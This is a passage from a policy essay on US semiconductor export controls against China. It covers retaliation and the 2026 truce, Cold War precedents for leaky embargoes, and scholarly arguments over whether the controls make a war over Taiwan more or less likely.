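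Tariffs caused the first round of retaliation, a chip measure the second and a broader export control the third. These causes are hard to separate completely, because Beijing halted exports in May using a licensing system that existed only because of the April tariffs. Without the trade war, China might have answered the Ascend guidance with something closer to its December 2024 mineral ban. The record supports the claim that chip controls bring retaliation, but it gives much less support to the claim that they alone would have produced the 2025 crisis.

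### The truce and the summits of 2026

Both governments have continued to impose restrictions on each other's companies during the truce. In June 2026 China added ten American firms to its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement, as Seth (2026) reported in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*. In August it tightened export controls on drones and their main components and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list in response to US restrictions on Chinese companies, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). In September the two sides extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

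On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Washington issued its rule on renting chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The leaders met anyway, for the third time that year. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and Xi called for cooperation on the security risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

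Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the dispute's focus had moved from tariffs to export controls. That makes the November rule a better test of Werner's forecast than anything in 2025, because tariffs would be a poor explanation for any serious restriction Beijing imposed in response.

### Whether retaliation worked

Retaliation between the United States and China escalated twice in 2025 and eased within weeks each time, and both sides used only economic measures. Washington then went further and licensed sales of the H200 chip to China. This counts against any suggestion that excluding China from advanced chips must lead to ever-greater escalation.

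But the easing also suggests that retaliation worked. Bresnick, who opposes the easing, says that China's rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into it. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought that Trump had gained little from the year's three summits, while Xi had improved his position. On this reading, the two countries' behavior looks more like mutual deterrence than a security dilemma, because each backed off after learning that the other could hurt it badly.

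Fear of losing rare earths does not fully explain Washington's decision to allow H200 exports, which also offered Nvidia sales and the US Treasury a 25 per cent tariff. Once Washington allowed the exports, Beijing held up imports of the chip while telling data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. This suggests that by 2026 Beijing cared more about building up its own suppliers than about access to American chips.

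Easing the restrictions also did not reverse China's response to them. When Washington cut off chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved money to Chinese software companies, and according to CSIS its sense of urgency did not fade when the ban ended a few weeks later. China used export controls again in January 2026, this time against Japan, and its rare-earth shipments there fell by 78 per cent in the first two months. So exclusion may reinforce itself in a weaker sense than Werner suggested, because even if a government lifts a restriction quickly, the other side keeps the factories and legal powers it built in response.

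The CSIS analysts support targeted controls for military purposes, but they also recommend talks with Beijing on common rules for export controls, including how each side adds companies to its lists. Their proposal is similar to Werner's for global guidelines, but more specific. The analysts think the arms race in export controls is unlikely to end soon without such talks.

### Leaks, and how far China has been slowed

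Controls can also grow without retaliation, because they leak. Lind and Mastanduno give the Cold War evidence in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, their 2025 study of CoCom. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had about a thousand KGB agents stealing foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that the American lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Companies in allied countries also broke the rules. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced milling equipment, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

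Leaks and scandals gave politicians reasons to ask for more controls. After Soviet troops drove into Afghanistan in trucks built at a plant with Western equipment, goods that had seemed harmless became a political issue. The number of Chinese companies on the US Entity List has grown in a similar way. According to CSIS, Washington added about ten a year between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024, many of them for helping Russia get round sanctions.

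Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to work less well than CoCom did. The Soviet Union obtained plenty of Western technology but used it badly, because its factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to innovate. Chinese companies are much better at learning from what they buy, copy or steal. American allies also have more to lose. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded a tenth of CoCom members' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

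The main problems the study identifies are poor enforcement and quarrels among allies, but it also contains evidence that helps defenders. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. A leaky embargo can still cause delay, which is all that Bresnick asks of the chip controls.

By late 2026 the controls appear to have slowed China much more in hardware than in AI models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. It puts the figure at about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest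 AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026), also at Epoch AI, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and think the export controls make it unlikely to catch up. Chinese models are much closer to American ones, partly because their makers have rented or smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek researchers estimate that the best Chinese models are three to six months behind, according to *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter drawing on press reports. The November rule targets rented chips, and the Chinese AI company Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

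## Whether the controls make war over Taiwan more likely

Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the advanced AI chips that Washington restricts. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, so the controls deny China the products of a place it might attack. Some critics think this makes an attack more likely. Their claim is narrower than Werner's warning that exclusion leads to conflict, and they can support it with a developed theory of how trade affects war.

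### What leaders expect from trade

Liberal theorists of international relations usually argue that trade discourages war, because fighting would interrupt it. Realists answer that a country dependent on foreign goods may fight to secure them. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, argued that trade can have either effect, depending on leaders' expectations about future trade.

In his trade expectations theory, leaders' expectations about future trade matter more than its present volume. When a rising state opens itself to trade, foreign markets and cheap materials make it richer, and the wealth eventually pays for military power. Trade also leaves the state dependent on countries that could cut it off. As long as its leaders expect trade to continue, they accept that risk and behave fairly moderately to avoid frightening their partners. If they come to expect restrictions, they foresee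 economic and then military decline, and they may decide to use force while they are still strong. Even aggressive steps short of war can make things worse, because they give trading partners new grounds for restrictions.

Copeland applied the theory to chips in *Foreign Affairs* on 23 August 2022, about six weeks before the October rules. He wrote that China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington would cut off that supply, he argued, they might decide to take the island at once to avoid long-term decline. In June of that year, a prominent Chinese economist had said that China should seize Taiwan's chip plants if it faced sanctions like those on Russia.

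He thought dependence on Taiwanese chips was restraining Beijing for the time being. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan that August, China fired missiles and held large exercises, but its trade sanctions fell mainly on Taiwanese farm goods and did not cover chips. He advised assuring Beijing that it could keep buying Taiwanese chips, while still denying it the Dutch machines used to make them.

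The October rules restricted both. But Copeland was not writing about those rules, and they fell well short of the cutoff he feared. They blocked the most powerful AI chips, whereas he was concerned with Taiwan's advanced chips in general, including the ones in phones. His theory still gives a reason to worry about the rules, because it depends on what Beijing expects next. After Sullivan's speech, Chinese officials could reasonably have expected more restrictions, and the US later imposed them.

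Copeland set out the theory in full in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), which covers 40 cases of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, and reported support for it in 86.7 per cent of them. Benjamin Fordham was the book's sharpest critic in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a discussion for H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians. He objected that the sample contains only crises, wars and the years that led up to them. It leaves out great powers that got along, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. Such a sample can show that leaders who went to war had often feared for their trade, but not how many leaders had the same fear and stayed at peace. Without that number, nobody can turn the 86.7 per cent into odds for China.

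### The oil embargo of 1941

Copeland relies most on the precedent of Japan. In the 1930s Japan was a rising industrial power with few raw materials, and America and Britain controlled the oil it needed. As the Western powers closed their markets, Japan tightened its hold on its neighbours, which gave those powers grounds for further restrictions. President Roosevelt cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded South-East Asia. China is also a rising power that depends on an input that Washington controls, and Copeland thinks its hopes of catching up depend on Taiwanese chips much as Japan's position depended on oil.

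The circumstances were very different, though. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937, and its troops had moved into southern Indochina just before the embargo. Roosevelt was responding to a conquest already under way, and Japan's leaders had to choose between giving up the war and widening it. China was not at war in October 2022, so its leaders did not face that choice.

Japan's need was also immediate. Its ships and aircraft burned oil every day, so once imports stopped, its navy grew weaker with each month of waiting. Chips work for years after delivery. Under a ban, China still has every chip it already owns, and its own factories can supply worse ones. China falls further behind than it otherwise would, which is a serious loss but doesn't force it to decide by a particular month whether to go to war.

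Japan could solve its oil shortage by conquest, because an army that captured the oil fields in the Dutch East Indies could pump the oil. Taiwan's chip plants would be far harder to use after an invasion.

Japan could in principle have ended the embargo by withdrawing its troops, though its leaders found that intolerable. China has no comparable way to get the chip controls lifted, which makes them look worse than the embargo in this respect.

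Oil may not fully explain even Japan's decision. Fordham notes that assassinations and other pressures had helped select an uncompromising group of leaders, who went to war though many of them expected to lose. Other men facing the same embargo might have backed down. The 1941 case is a fair warning against suddenly cutting a country off from something it cannot do without. Sanctions on China like those on Russia might come close to that, but a ban on one class of chips is much milder.

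### Whether China would seize the factories

In *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* (January 2025), the journalist Robert Wright argued that American chip restrictions could lead to war in Taiwan, and complained that the foreign-policy establishment had hardly discussed the danger. The strength of his warning depends on how a chip shortage would lead to an invasion. China might attack to capture Taiwan's chip factories. Or it might want to attack anyway, for political reasons, and the shortage would remove its reason to spare the factories.

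The best case against the idea of capture comes from within the restraint camp. McCallion (2022) wrote *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, a Defense Priorities paper dated two days before the October rules, mainly to answer hawks who wanted America to protect the factories. Some of them feared that China would leap ahead of the United States by seizing Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which then made over 92 per cent of the world's advanced logic chips.

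McCallion thought the factories would be a "hollow prize". Fighting could easily damage them, and an uncontrolled shutdown alone can ruin equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace. A Chinese occupier would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers. Even an undamaged plant would need a constant supply of foreign machines and materials. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An industry report he cited listed at least 50 bottlenecks in the supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries. America and its allies could cut off these supplies after an invasion, and the captured plants would soon fall behind. He added that China was still poaching Taiwanese engineers and spending heavily on its own industry, which suggests it wasn't counting on conquest.

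This is a strong answer to Copeland's scenario. Copeland conceded that an attack might destroy the plants, and a government that took Taiwan for its chips would probably end up with fewer chips than before. The controls on tools strengthen the answer, because China could not keep captured plants running until it could make the machines and parts itself.

McCallion argued that limited competition over technology need not lead to war over territory. He wanted Washington to keep chip policy, which he considered mainly an economic matter, separate from decisions about alliances and troops. The moves he called provocative were visits to Taiwan by senior officials, large military build-ups and a firm promise to defend the island. A build-up takes years, so it could persuade Beijing to attack before its chances of success got worse.

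Advocates of restraint therefore disagree about the chip controls, though nearly all of them want calmer relations over Taiwan. Wright and Werner treat the controls as a cause of war, while McCallion thought competition over technology could stay separate from the dispute over the island. He did write "limited", and he had not yet seen the October rules, so he might have judged them too broad. But his colleague Kavanagh discussed the controls two years later without treating them as a danger to peace. A reader can want America to promise less to Taiwan without accepting that selling China fewer chips makes war more likely.

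### Whether China would lose a reason to hold back

The second danger is that the controls could weaken China's reason to avoid a war, even if it expected to capture nothing. Writers on Taiwan have long called its chip industry a silicon shield. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney 2024) traces the idea to a comparison with Kuwait's oil, in which Taiwan's chips mattered so much that the United States would fight to protect them. By 2021 China depended on the chips as well, which gave it its own reason not to start a war that would stop production.

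Export controls weaken China's reason to keep Taiwan's chip plants intact. A December 2022 commentary in the Taipei Times warned that cutting China off entirely from advanced chips could leave it with "nothing to lose by invading". That is plainly exaggerated, since a war would put China's other imports, its export markets and possibly the Communist Party's rule at risk, but a weaker version is harder to dismiss. If China cannot buy TSMC's best chips, it would lose less than before from a war that destroys the plants, while America would lose just as much.

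McCallion thought China's dependence on Taiwanese chips was a weak deterrent to begin with. He cited an industry estimate that losing Taiwan's chip output for a year would cost electronics makers worldwide about $490 billion, but also a RAND estimate that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 per cent. If Beijing would accept that damage to prevent Taiwan's independence, he reasoned, a chip shortage would hardly stop it. He expected that if a shortage could deter Beijing, it would wait to attack until China could make its own chips.

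The last step is a bigger problem for his side of the argument than he acknowledges. If a cautious Beijing would wait for self-sufficiency, anything that speeds up self-sufficiency shortens the wait, and many critics say the controls do this. He could reply that chips are too small a part of the decision for this to matter much. That is probably right for a government that has already decided to fight, but it may not be for an undecided one, which a smaller expected loss could sway.

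China might also attack to deny the United States chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American AI now depends on Taiwanese factories more than Chinese AI does, partly because the controls have cut China off from them. If China's leaders believed the United States was about to gain a lasting lead through AI, they could slow it by halting production at the factories, whether the plants were left intact or destroyed. McCallion's "hollow prize" argument does not answer this, because China would not need to run the plants.

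China would gain less from an attack of this kind once America relied less on Taiwan for chips. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that America could reduce that reliance much before 2030. Bresnick defends the controls, so his worry does not come from support for restraint.

But he and Powers-Riggs say that politics will remain Beijing's main consideration. They also give reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy, corruption in the army and the possibility that he thinks American talk of superhuman AI is overblown. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones. A government would hardly start a war to close a gap of that size, though the danger would grow if the gap widened.

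### Supply links that deter

The fullest argument that controls weaken deterrence comes from two political scientists outside the restraint institutes. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that the whole network of suppliers behind TSMC protects Taiwan, and that the idea of a "silicon shield" puts too much weight on the company itself. They call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have a good reason to seize it. But TSMC depends on Dutch machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, so China would capture factories it could not run. Japan could seize oil fields by invading, but no single invasion could capture a supply chain spread across so many countries.

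They argue that what countries trade matters more than how much. The size of Russia's trade with Europe did not stop it from invading Ukraine, and Russia managed to redirect its energy exports afterward. They think dependence on a chokepoint gives a much stronger reason for peace.

Scholten and Pham tested the idea in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2026). They examined all international crises and whether each escalated, using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to go with an outcome. They concluded that trade within complex supply chains promotes peace on the whole and that bringing production home can unintentionally harm peace. A case study of Taiwan, China and the United States illustrates how this might work with chips.

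The design addresses part of Fordham's complaint about Copeland because it compares crises that escalated with crises that didn't. But it includes only crises, so it reveals little about disputes that supply links kept from becoming crises. The method also doesn't estimate how much a supply link lowers the risk of war, and the chip case can't provide that estimate because the war it concerns hasn't happened. The study gives some support to the view that irreplaceable inputs deter war, but it can't show how much a given export control raises the risk of war.

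Pham and Scholten argue that policies such as tariffs, subsidies for domestic factories and broad export controls weaken the network. A threat to cut off supplies deters China only while the supplies still flow, because if Washington withholds them in peacetime, China has to find replacements and then has less to lose in a crisis. They would limit controls to technology with direct military uses and attach end dates and clear conditions for removal. They also worry that the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it made its own chips. Many restraint writers would count that as a gain, and McCallion recommended moving production home or to allies so that America would depend less on the island.

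One fact complicates this argument: ASML was already barred from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, before October 2022, so the West cannot threaten to stop those sales. TSMC's plants would still be useless to an invader because of these machines, as McCallion argued. To make an attack more damaging to China in other ways, Washington and its allies would need to threaten to cut off things it still buys, such as older machines, spare parts and design software.

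### Keeping China dependent on purpose

Matthew Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, also sees value in dependence but reaches nearly the opposite policy. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), he proposed tighter controls on the means of making chips, so that China would have to keep importing chips. He argued that Beijing would then be less confident that it could withstand the loss of supplies if it attacked Taiwan. He also wanted to stop China from dominating the chip market and using that position against others. He compared chips to oil, saying the aim was to keep China from becoming OPEC, the exporters' cartel, rather than to cut off China's supply.

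He would have extended the ban on chipmaking tools to the older 28-nanometre generation and pressed the Dutch to stop selling China the machines used for it. He also suggested restricting the power supplies, vacuum systems and other parts that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. The October rules already covered some components, but NAURA, China's largest toolmaker, had been buying from many American, Japanese and European suppliers. He accepted that export controls usually delay a rival and rarely stop it. The introduction to his chapter warns that the plan could be costly for Western firms and might slow progress in chips worldwide.

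Pottinger and Copeland nearly agree on what to sell China. Both would let it buy chips, though Pottinger would exclude those meant for advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and both would withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines. They disagree about what to tell Beijing. Copeland wanted Washington to promise not to exploit China's dependence, while Pottinger wanted China's leaders to fear what would happen to their supplies in a war. By Copeland's theory, a campaign to keep China dependent would itself make Beijing more pessimistic about the future. Pottinger could answer that China would keep its chips as long as it kept the peace, but his ban on older chipmaking tools would apply even in peacetime.

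American policy in 2026, which licenses H200 sales but still limits chipmaking tools, is closer to what both men recommended than the 2022 rules were. Yet Beijing has held up the chips at its own border. A government that expects a supplier to exploit its dependence can refuse to become dependent, even if this hurts its AI companies, and then neither reassurance nor the threat of a cutoff would have much effect.

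Pham and Scholten disagree with Pottinger mainly about whether controls prolong China's dependence or end it sooner. Over a few years the evidence favours Pottinger. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Pham and Scholten themselves cite assessments that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030. They admit that their case assumes the risk of war is spread over both the short and long term, and say that analysts who expect war soon and less danger later might prefer the technological edge. But Pham and Scholten doubt that Washington is getting that edge while it keeps tightening and loosening the rules. If Kavanagh is right about the timing, the controls offer little protection against an invasion as early as 2027.
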